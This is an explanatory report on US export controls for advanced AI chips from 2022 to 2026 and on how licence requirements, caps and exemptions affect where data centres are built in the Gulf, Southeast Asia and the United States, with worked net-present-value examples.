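# Export controls and where AI data centres are built: the Gulf, Southeast Asia and the United States

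## What is restricted, and which countries need a licence

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips. Large AI data centres are of little use without these chips, so the restrictions also give the US government influence over where companies can build them. The US Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022, mainly for China, and extended them a year later to the Gulf states and many other countries. In 2025 it adopted and then dropped a worldwide system of caps, and in November 2026 it added Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia to the controls. Meanwhile, investors had chosen the Gulf and Southeast Asia for some of the largest data centres planned outside the United States and China. It is still unclear whether the controls moved any of that construction to the United States, or only changed who owns the sites, who rents them and when they open.

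### Chips, power and the reach of US law

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Training a large AI model can take tens of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. The site also contains servers, memory, network cables, transformers, backup generators and chillers, which keep the chips running and cool. Builders describe a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts).

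Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips. AMD sells a rival line, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. All four have their chips made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

As a rule of thumb, 100 MW supports about 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips and 1 GW supports about 350,000, or nearly 2.9 kilowatts a chip. The chip itself draws roughly 1 to 1.4 kilowatts, and the rest covers the other processors, the network, cooling and some reserve. An efficiently run site fits more chips per megawatt, so this figure suits only rough comparisons.

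*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists about 100,000 Blackwell chips for the planned first gigawatt of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, and 18,000 for the first phase of a planned 500 MW cluster in Saudi Arabia. By the rule of thumb, those chips would use about 290 MW and 50 MW. The developers were probably announcing the power each site would have when finished, but only the chips they expected to receive first. The announced capacity therefore gives little idea of how many chips the owner has permission to buy.

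Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can cover a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre even if it never enters the United States. The rule applies to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Every leading foundry depends on American machines and design software, so in practice the rule covers every advanced AI chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces these controls, introduced new and wider versions of the rule in October 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The version for advanced chips now applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept it that way in November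 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can therefore add a country to the licence list without needing new authority over the factories.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule issued in January of that year, requires foundries and the firms that package finished chips to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show this, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company has its headquarters.

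### How BIS decides whether a shipment needs a licence

An export licence is the US government's permission for one shipment, or for a set quantity of goods, and it may carry conditions on who uses them and how. Whether an AI chip needs one depends first on its computing power. BIS measures this as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

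The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The H100 runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower the figure by quoting a different precision. The formula ignores the roughly doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros. The main threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP. Lower thresholds apply to chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. BIS now also adds up TPP across whole data centres. The November 2026 rule sets a limit of 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H100s, for computing supplied to Chinese companies.

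For a chip above the threshold, the exporter looks up the destination in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, which sorts countries into groups. Group A contains allies and members of arms-control arrangements, with the closest partners in A:5 and the next closest in A:6. Group D contains countries that concern US officials, with D:1 covering national security, D:2 nuclear matters, D:3 chemical and biological weapons, D:4 missile technology, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can appear under several headings.

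Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless it also belongs to A:5 or A:6. The controls reached the Gulf because BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under missile technology (D:4). BIS had not drawn up that list with data centres in mind. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the three groups, and until November 2026 exporters could generally ship them the same chips without a licence.

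A company with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, or with a parent there, also needs a licence wherever it operates, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm needs one just as its parent in Shanghai does. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates this requirement to 17 November 2023.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover cloud computing capacity, and it took the same position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy chips for its own building in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent time on someone else's chips. The November 2026 rule placed limits on such rentals.

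### The controls since 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) was the first of these rules, and *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised it. The 2023 rule kept the licence requirement for all of China and extended the controls to more products and countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

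| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rule | Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Revised chip rule, in force from 17 November | The requirement reaches D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, including the Gulf states, and Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere |
| October 2024 | Data-centre validated end user programme | Operators that pass a US review can receive chips without a licence for each shipment |
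| January 2025 | Diffusion Rule | BIS sorts the world into three tiers and caps chips for the middle one |
| May 2025 | Abandonment of the Diffusion Rule | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| July 2026 | UAE rule | The UAE government and named companies can receive AI chips without a licence |
| November 2026 | Rule on remote access | Exporters need a licence for five more countries and for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered customers on a large scale |

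The 2024 programme offered operators a way to avoid repeated applications. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments decide on each applicant. They can ask for a list of current and potential customers, the site's physical and network security plans, and an account of its supply chain. The host country's government has to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology. An approved operator reports twice a year on its stock of chips, its customers and what they use the computing for. It may have to admit American inspectors, and it can move chips only to another of its own approved sites. Operators in D:5 countries cannot use the programme. A year after it opened, none of the four large Gulf projects that Chavez examined had been publicly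 reported to have validated status.

Exporters were due to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations. For the next eighteen months the written law required a licence for AI chips to every country, while BIS enforced it only for the older list of destinations and for Chinese-headquartered buyers. Anyone equipping a data centre in Malaysia during that time relied on an announcement that BIS could have withdrawn. Some exporters also doubted whether the rule on Chinese subsidiaries still applied, until BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it did, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

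### Who needs a licence in December 2026

The table covers chips above the main threshold. The country groups come from BIS's list as it stood in August 2026, after the change for the UAE.

| Country | Country group | Licence needed? | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A:5 (D:3 and D:4 until July 2026) | Yes, except for approved recipients | UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies until April 2027, eight US companies and their subsidiaries |
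| Saudi Arabia | D:3, D:4 | Yes | No general exemption |
| Qatar | D:3, D:4 | Yes | No general exemption |
| Kuwait | D:3, D:4 | Yes | No general exemption |
| Bahrain | D:3, D:4 | Yes | No general exemption |
| Malaysia | None in D | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Companies with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, subject to reporting |
| Singapore | A:6 | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | As for Malaysia |
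| Thailand | None in D | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | As for Malaysia |
| Indonesia | None in D | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | As for Malaysia |
| Vietnam | D:1, D:3 | Yes | No general exemption |

All ten countries now need licences, but their country groups no longer explain why. The UAE is in A:5 with Japan and Britain, and countries in that group normally don't need a licence. BIS wrote a separate clause to keep the requirement for the UAE, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* sets out, and then exempted specific recipients by name. Singapore's membership of A:6 did not exempt it either, because the November rule lists it individually.

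The exemptions matter more to an investor than the general licence requirements. Amazon or Microsoft can fill a data centre in Johor or Abu Dhabi with chips without applying for a licence, provided the customers raise no export-control concerns. Either company has to apply in Riyadh, because the Saudi requirement depends on the destination. A Malaysian or Thai company has to apply even in its own country.

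Vietnam's position may change. The Vietnamese government says President Trump told the country's leader, To Lam, in February 2026 that he would have agencies remove Vietnam from the restricted list (The Star, *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi*, 2026). *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (US-ASEAN Business Council, 2026) identifies the relevant headings as D:1 and D:3. Vietnam was still under both in August. Removal from D:1 would be enough to end the licence requirement for chips, unless BIS then named Vietnam separately, as it did Malaysia.

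### What officials want from the controls

The first aim is to keep advanced computing away from China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of BIS's November rule, warns that Chinese and other adversary companies could use such computing to train models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS added the five countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent to them will end up elsewhere. A BIS press release (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round limits on physical shipments.

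Washington makes exceptions to this aim. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 is a more capable successor to the H100.

The second aim is to keep the largest clusters of chips in the United States or under American operators. Officials state this aim less directly, and it appears mostly in the conditions they attach. The January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and bars exporters from diverting foundry capacity away from American orders. The UAE rule promises the Emirates chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". The November rule exempts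 American companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil from the licence that local companies need.

These conditions have different effects on where data centres are built. The limits on sales to China reserve chips for data centres in the United States. The exemptions for American companies make it easier for them to build in Malaysia or the UAE, so they favour American ownership but not construction in the United States.

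## How a licence requirement changes the choice of where to build

An investor who can choose between Texas, Abu Dhabi and Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, will normally build where the data centre is worth most. That depends on what the site and chips cost, how soon they start earning revenue, how much rent customers pay and how fast that rent falls. A licence requirement can change most of these at once. Investors can compare its effect with that of an ordinary advantage, such as cheap electricity, by calculating how each changes the data centre's net present value.

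### What a site is worth when no licence is needed

Net present value (NPV) is the money a project brings in minus the money it costs, with later sums counting for less. A company that can earn 6% a year elsewhere treats $106 next year as worth $100 today. For a data centre with one set of chips:

NPV = −S − C / (1 + r)^T + Σ (R_k − E_k) / (1 + r)^(T + k − ½), for k = 1 to n

S is the cost of the site: land, building, power connection and cooling. C is the cost of the chips and the servers and network around them. T is the number of years until the site has both power and chips. R_k is the rent in the kth year of operation, E_k is that year's electricity bill, and n is the number of years the chips run. The cost of capital, r, is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. The ½ is there because a year's rent comes in, on average, halfway through the year.

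Gulf governments advertise their cheap electricity. Their plans depend on turning it into computing power faster than others can, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the region. A 100 MW site with 35,000 chips would use 876 million kWh a year at full power, so electricity that is 3 cents per kWh cheaper would save about $26 million a year. If each chip rented for $3 an hour year-round, the chips would earn about $920 million a year. Losing six months of that rent would outweigh more than 17 years of savings on electricity.

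Rents for current chips are about three times as high. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November. CFi.CN's Chinese market report *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) gives a reading of $8.92 from the price-index firm Ornn, up from $6.38 three months earlier. Owners don't rent out every chip every hour, however, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) assume 70% use in *The Compute Coalition*. At $9 an hour and 70% use, the site earns $1.93 billion a year, and the cheaper power saves the equivalent of about five days' rent each year.

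By that measure six months' rent is worth 37 years of cheap power, but the comparison exaggerates because an owner who opens six months late postpones much of the income and loses only part of it. The NPV formula separates the two. In this example, the chips and other computing equipment cost $3 billion and the site costs $1 billion. (Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that put equipment at 70 to 80% of the total.) The chips run for four years, their rent falls by 20% a year as better ones appear, power costs 7.5 cents per kWh and capital costs 6%. The example leaves out staff, repairs and tax. On the day the site has power, the four years of income are worth $4.93 billion, and the NPV is about $930 million.

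This result depends heavily on the rent. The project breaks even at about $7.40 an hour in the first year. At $6.38, the price Ornn reported three months earlier, it would lose about $570 million on its first set of chips. Large customers with multi-year contracts also usually pay less than the quoted hourly price.

The cost of capital varies just as widely. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, pays 7% on nearly all its debt because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its ordinary bonds, however, now want 15 to 16%. At 15%, the example's NPV falls from $930 million to $330 million. A local developer in Johor or Riyadh without a highly rated customer probably faces a rate closer to the higher one, so it has less margin to absorb licence problems.

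### What a licence requirement adds

A licence requirement brings in four more quantities: a further delay of D years, a probability p that the government says yes, a yearly cost K of meeting the conditions, and a yearly chance w that the government later withdraws its permission. If A is what the site would be worth without the chips, for instance to another buyer, then:

Expected NPV = −S + p × [−C / (1 + r)^(T + D) + Σ (1 − w)^k × (R_k − E_k − K) / (1 + r)^(T + D + k − ½)] + (1 − p) × A

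The table changes one thing at a time in the worked example.

| What happens | NPV |
|---|---|
| No licence needed | $930 million |
| Six-month wait; the owner pays on delivery and gets chips that earn as much as the original ones would have | $880 million |
| Six-month wait; the owner pays on delivery, but the same chips now rent for about a tenth less | $350 million |
| Six-month wait; the owner has already paid for the chips and still retires them on the original date | $10 million |
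| 80% chance of a licence; the site is worth nothing without one | $550 million |
| Licence for only half the chips | −$30 million |
| Limits on tenants reduce use from 70% to 60% | $190 million |
| Permission ends after two years and the chips have to stop | −$830 million |

The same six-month wait can cost from about $55 million to $920 million, depending on when the owner pays for the chips. If the chips are already paid for and sitting in a warehouse, the wait costs about $920 million, because the owner loses the half-year in which they would have earned most. If the owner pays only on delivery and the chips are just as profitable then, the business starts six months later and the wait costs about $55 million. An investor could sensibly accept that in exchange for cheaper power, because paying 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour for four years saves about $94 million.

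Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so payment on delivery is closer to present practice. They expect this to change as operators sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates. A late buyer may also face a higher price. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia has revised its pricing for its 2028 financial year because its costs are rising. Rents don't always fall while a buyer waits, and Ornn's reading for the B200 rose by 40% in three months.

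If construction starts before the licence is granted, the licence causes delay only if it arrives after the site has power. An investor who applies on the first day of a 22-month construction project and gets an answer after six months loses no time, but starts spending the $1 billion before knowing the answer. If the site would be worth nothing without the chips, the investment in this example needs at least a 52% chance of approval to break even. If the investor could sell the site for half its cost, 35% would be enough. Waiting for the licence before building avoids this risk but adds the whole licensing period to the construction time.

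Governments can also approve part of a request. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, enough chips for a 100 MW data centre in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. A partial licence is expensive for a company that has already built for the full number, because half the chips bring in half the income while the building costs the same.

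Licence conditions that require guards, audits and reports are cheap at this scale. Even $10 million a year would take only $36 million off the NPV. A condition that keeps out paying customers costs far more. In the example, a fall in use from 70% to 60% takes nearly $740 million off the NPV. Some approvals also come with pressure to invest in the United States, as the UAE's did. That cost is harder to state because an American data centre can be profitable too. It is the difference between what the investor earns there and what the same money would have earned elsewhere.

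Withdrawal matters most in the first three years of operation, because the example's owner does not recover the full $4 billion until late in the third year and would take a loss if ordered to stop before then. A milder and more likely form of withdrawal would leave installed chips running and block new ones. The first set of chips would still pay for itself, but the building lasts much longer than the chips. With a new set every four years, a site that operates for twelve years needs three deliveries, and so may need permission three times. The exemption for two Emirati companies ends in April 2027, which gives them a reason to take delivery of as many chips as possible before then. According to Just Security, even the more lasting part of the UAE's new status could be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington.

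### A published model of ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Two of them also wrote the Just Security article. They imagine a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, building the same 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries and filling it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The countries include the United States and the UAE but not Saudi Arabia or Malaysia.

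The model covers twelve years of income and costs, with new chips every four years, and then adds a resale value of eight times average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Its main inputs are a first-year rent of $10 per chip-hour, 70% use, a cost of capital of 6% after inflation, and US electricity at 7.5 cents per kWh. Construction costs, electricity prices, taxes and building times vary by country. The results average two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on its own gas turbines until the connection is ready. The model has no separate term for export licences.

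Before the war with Iran, the UAE came first. A site there took about 22 months from project approval to first operation, against 24 in the United States, and was worth 3.5% more. The United States was second, Finland and Canada took the next two places, and India was fifth. Britain needed 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42, and Germany came last. (In the team's wartime scenarios the UAE drops below the United States.)

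An American site was worth about $10 billion over its life, and the team calculated how much various changes would take away:

| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 1-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
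| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Most of the loss from delay in this model comes from discounting. At 6%, receiving $10 billion a year late lowers its present value by about $570 million, close to the $543 million in the table. The delay is therefore similar to the cheapest wait in the worked example, where the owner pays on delivery and gets chips that are just as profitable. The losses are larger than in that example because the site's value includes later sets of chips and the resale. An owner whose chips sat unused would lose much more. The model discounts in whole years, so its figures for shorter delays are somewhat irregular.

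Even on these mild terms, a licence could have decided the choice between the UAE and the United States. The UAE's 3.5% lead is worth about $350 million, almost exactly the cost of a six-month delay. Electricity that is 3 cents cheaper would be 40% below the model's American price. If the effect of power prices scales proportionally, that would save about $176 million over the life of the site, roughly the cost of a three-month delay. A six-month delay therefore costs about twice what the cheaper power saves, a much smaller ratio than the simple comparison with lost rent gives.

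The UAE's lead over the United States is only two months, and it is uncertain. The team estimated American building times from 20 projects tracked by the research group Epoch AI. Sites with their own power averaged 13 months and sites on the grid averaged 25, which the team raised to 18 and 30 because newer projects wait longer. The Emirati figure is based largely on Epoch AI's forecast for one unfinished campus, Stargate UAE, and the team has only moderate-to-low confidence in its timelines outside the United States.

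The model also assumes the same rents everywhere. When the team checked the prices that Google and Amazon charge for an older generation of chips, most countries fell within a 10% band. But a 5% rise in rent adds about 8.5% to the value of a site, so a price difference well within that band could put the United States ahead of the UAE. Similarly, if a licence condition restricting tenants reduced a site's rent by 5%, the site would lose more value than the UAE's advantage over the United States.

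A second comparison, GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, also considers a 100 MW site and finds that total costs in the UAE and the United States are about the same. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimates that energy is cheaper in the United States, where the main drawbacks are higher building costs and slow permits. The comparison does not model how long a grid connection takes. Together, the two studies suggest that the Gulf's attraction before the war was speed, and perhaps subsidies, more than cheap power. If a licence is slow to arrive, the Gulf loses its advantage in speed.

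### What can happen to a restricted project

A licence requirement can move a project to the United States or a third country, leave it in place with a different owner or tenant, or delay it, sometimes permanently.

How a licence requirement affects the choice of site depends partly on who is investing. A hyperscaler serves customers in many countries, so if it has a licence problem in Riyadh, it can usually build its next 100 MW in Texas or Johor instead, whichever has the higher NPV. Humain and G42 exist largely to give their own countries computing power, and a data centre in Texas would make money but wouldn't serve that purpose. They are more likely to wait, or to accept American owners and customers. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors, which would change its ownership but leave its data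 centres in Abu Dhabi.

Data centre investment has moved to a third country before, for reasons unrelated to export controls. Singapore stopped approving large new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and investment went across the border to Johor in Malaysia. Capacity there rose from almost nothing in 2020 to about 400 MW in 2024, according to the *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026) from AMRO, a regional economic research office. Johor could use Singapore's undersea cables and some of its skilled workers, and electricity was cheaper in Malaysia than in the other large economies of Southeast Asia. The developers also wanted to stay near their customers, which they could not have done by building in the United States.

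Refusing an export licence is more likely to move computing capacity to the United States when chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that cannot go to Riyadh goes to another buyer who could not otherwise have had it. That buyer is probably American, because the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If chips were plentiful, American companies would already own as many as they wanted, and refusing the licence would only reduce Nvidia's sales.

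The chips also need somewhere to run, and American power is scarce too. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by a research firm that tracks the chip industry, describes American grids for data centres as reaching their physical limits. At about 2.9 kilowatts a chip, the most that the United States can gain is:

Extra chips in the United States = the smaller of (chips refused abroad) and (spare American power ÷ 2.9 kW)

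If Washington refuses a licence to ship 35,000 chips to a foreign site and American data centres have 40 MW of spare power, only about 14,000 of those chips can run in the United States right away. The other 21,000 go to a third country or sit unused until more power is available.

In late 2026 the evidence on chip supply is mixed. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. At current rents, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months, according to CFi.CN. Both figures suggest that buyers still want more chips than they can get. But while rents have risen, the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, has fallen. Analysts use both prices to measure demand for AI (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). If tokens keep getting cheaper, AI companies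 will find it harder to pay these rents.

Some AI developers already have more computing power than they need. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups may have committed to too many servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX has cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and expects the limits on Chinese companies in Southeast Asia to free still more chips for American users in the short term. CFi.CN also warns that more chips could be produced than data centres can take. In that case, refusing a chip to Riyadh would not add to American capacity, because American companies would already have chips waiting for power.

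## The 2025 caps on large clusters in tier two countries

The Diffusion Rule came closer than any other US measure to dictating where companies put their AI chips. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. It limited how many chips most countries could import and required approved American operators to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS dropped the rule two days before exporters had to comply. In the four months between the announcement and that decision, investors had to plan without knowing whether the limits would apply.

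### Who could buy how many chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then relaxed or tightened that requirement for three tiers of countries. Tier one consisted of the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these countries could generally import chips to any of them without a licence once they had certified that they would follow the rules. Tier three consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, for which BIS kept its existing restrictions. Every other country was in tier two, including the Gulf states, India, Malaysia and Singapore. A Malaysian company building in Germany would still have needed a licence, because the exemption depended on where a company was headquartered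 as well as where it was building.

BIS set each tier two country a cap of 790 million TPP on chips shipped under ordinary licences from 2025 to the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached the cap and refuse them afterwards, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS could double the cap if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

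The cap allowed fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A country could therefore have imported about 22,000 B200s, enough for a 63 MW data centre.

A developer could not reserve part of the cap in advance. Each licence application needed a purchase order for the chips, and licences would generally last one year. A company that bought land in 2025 for a data centre opening in 2027 would not have known how much of the cap its competitors would use first. BIS started counting exports towards the cap on 13 January, although exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Until then, Malaysian buyers could still import chips without a licence, but each shipment would have left less of the cap for later.

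Small orders were exempt. Any buyer outside tier three could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That would be enough for a university or a company with modest needs, but the same allowance in B200s would fill only about 2 MW of data centre capacity.

Anyone planning a large site in a tier two country would have wanted validated end user status, which the Diffusion Rule split into national and universal versions. A company from any tier one or tier two country could apply for the national version, and each approval covered one country. An approved company's allowance was separate from the country cap and grew each quarter until 2027. BIS set the allowances to keep these companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

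| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | Power for the B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 2 MW |
| Country cap to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 | 63 MW |
| Doubled country cap | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | 125 MW |
| National approval, early 2025, per company and country | 633 million | 40,000 | 18,000 | 50 MW |
| National approval, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | 126 MW |
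| National approval, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 119,000 | 340 MW |
| National approval, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 | 400 MW |

These allowances were large enough for an ordinary AI data centre but not for the biggest campuses. The 100,000 Blackwell chips planned for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE total at least 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times the country cap. A single Emirati company with national approval could not have held that many chips until the last quarter of 2026.

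Universal approval was open only to companies that were headquartered in tier one or whose ultimate parent was. It covered sites anywhere outside tier three and set no fixed limit on the number of chips, but it limited how a company could divide them between countries. BIS meant to decide complete applications within 30 days. The company then had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. The notice period need not have caused any delay, because a large site takes much longer than six months to build and the company could have given notice during construction.

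Approval also came with security conditions. Operators needed a yearly outside audit against a demanding US government standard, and they could not depend on Chinese companies for advanced chips or networking equipment. They also needed separate permission to train any model with more than 10^26 operations outside tier one. According to Perkins Coie, this threshold was about twice the computing used for the most advanced models of the time. An approved American company could therefore have run its best models in Malaysia, but it would have needed permission to train the next generation there. For a developer hoping to rent a whole campus to an AI company for training, that condition could have mattered as much as the number of chips allowed.

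### How the location limits worked

A company with universal approval could keep no more than 25% of its computing power outside tier one, and no more than 7% in any one tier two country. An American company also had to keep at least 50% in the United States. BIS would have measured these shares in TPP and counted the chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. For an American operator with one million identical chips, the limits come to:

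| Location | Share of the operator's chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All tier one countries, including the United States | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All tier two countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one tier two country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

Running 70,000 Blackwell chips takes about 200 MW. The operator would have to use at least four countries to place all 250,000 chips allowed in tier two.

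The 7% limit would have been a serious obstacle to a very large campus in one country. The smallest worldwide fleet that allows a given number of chips there is:

Worldwide fleet = chips in the country ÷ 0.07

To put 500,000 chips in one tier two country, an operator would need a total fleet of about 7.1 million, with at least 3.6 million in the United States. By the usual rule of thumb, the campus would draw 1.4 GW and the whole fleet about 20 GW. Microsoft had reportedly bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100s by early 2025, so it would have needed almost 15 times as many chips. If an operator instead spread the 500,000 chips over four tier two countries, a fleet of two million would be enough, because only the 25% limit would matter. The rule therefore discouraged concentrating chips in one country much more than building in tier two as a whole.

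It is less clear that the limits would have caused more construction in the United States. An operator already at the 7% limit in Malaysia that wanted 10,000 more chips there would have had to add about 133,000 elsewhere. No company would have built that much just to expand in Johor. The operator would have added those chips only if it already had a use for them, and would otherwise have left its Malaysian capacity unchanged. The 7% limit would therefore have worked like a cap that rose as the operator grew.

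The 50% requirement could have moved construction more directly, but only for companies close to the limit. Most of the world's advanced AI clusters were already in the United States, so many American operators probably had well over half of their chips there.

American companies may also have had a way round the limits. As Perkins Coie reads the rule, BIS would normally have approved ordinary licences for companies headquartered in tier one, even for sites in tier two. A company could therefore have applied for a licence for each shipment instead of accepting the conditions of universal approval. It is unclear how far BIS would have tolerated this, and a cloud company building dozens of sites would have had good reason to prefer a single approval.

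### Reactions in Malaysia

Malaysia was building far more data centre capacity than the country cap could have supplied with chips. Hong Leong, a Malaysian investment bank, cited 505 MW in operation at the end of 2024 and another 1,313 MW under construction or committed, according to TechNode Global. It also cited a SemiAnalysis forecast of 3,240 MW by 2027. SemiAnalysis thought that figure made sense only if the buildings were for AI. The country cap would have allowed enough B200s to fill about 63 MW. Nearly all of Malaysia's large AI sites would have needed tenants with validated status, or American tenants with their own licences.

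Local analysts disagreed about how many tenants would qualify. Another bank, RHB, became more cautious about the sector in January. In a note reported by TechNode Global, it estimated that colocation companies, which rent out space in their buildings, accounted for about 70% of Malaysia's existing and planned capacity. It expected colocation companies with Chinese owners or customers to lose most. Hong Leong was less worried because companies with American headquarters, which could probably get universal approval, accounted for 91% of the $23.3 billion in major investments announced over the previous year.

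Both banks could be right, because a hyperscaler often puts its chips in a colocation company's building. Under the rule, the owner of the chips had to apply for approval, and so did the operator if that was a different company. The landlord might only have had to give BIS written assurances. If Microsoft rented the building, the chips would count towards Microsoft's 7%. A Chinese tenant could not have brought in its own chips without a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. RHB had good reason to worry about landlords with Chinese customers, but the 70% figure overstates how much of the market was at risk.

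A third bank, MIDF, thought the fears were overblown. According to TechNode Global, it calculated that 7% of Google's computing power alone was equal to about 40,800 H100s, more than enough to train an advanced model. But that is equivalent to only about 18,000 B200s, which would fill roughly 50 MW. Adding 7% of Microsoft's 485,000 H100s brings the total to a little over 90 MW. To fill all 1,313 MW then planned in Malaysia with Blackwell chips, companies with universal approval would together have needed about 6.6 million chips worldwide.

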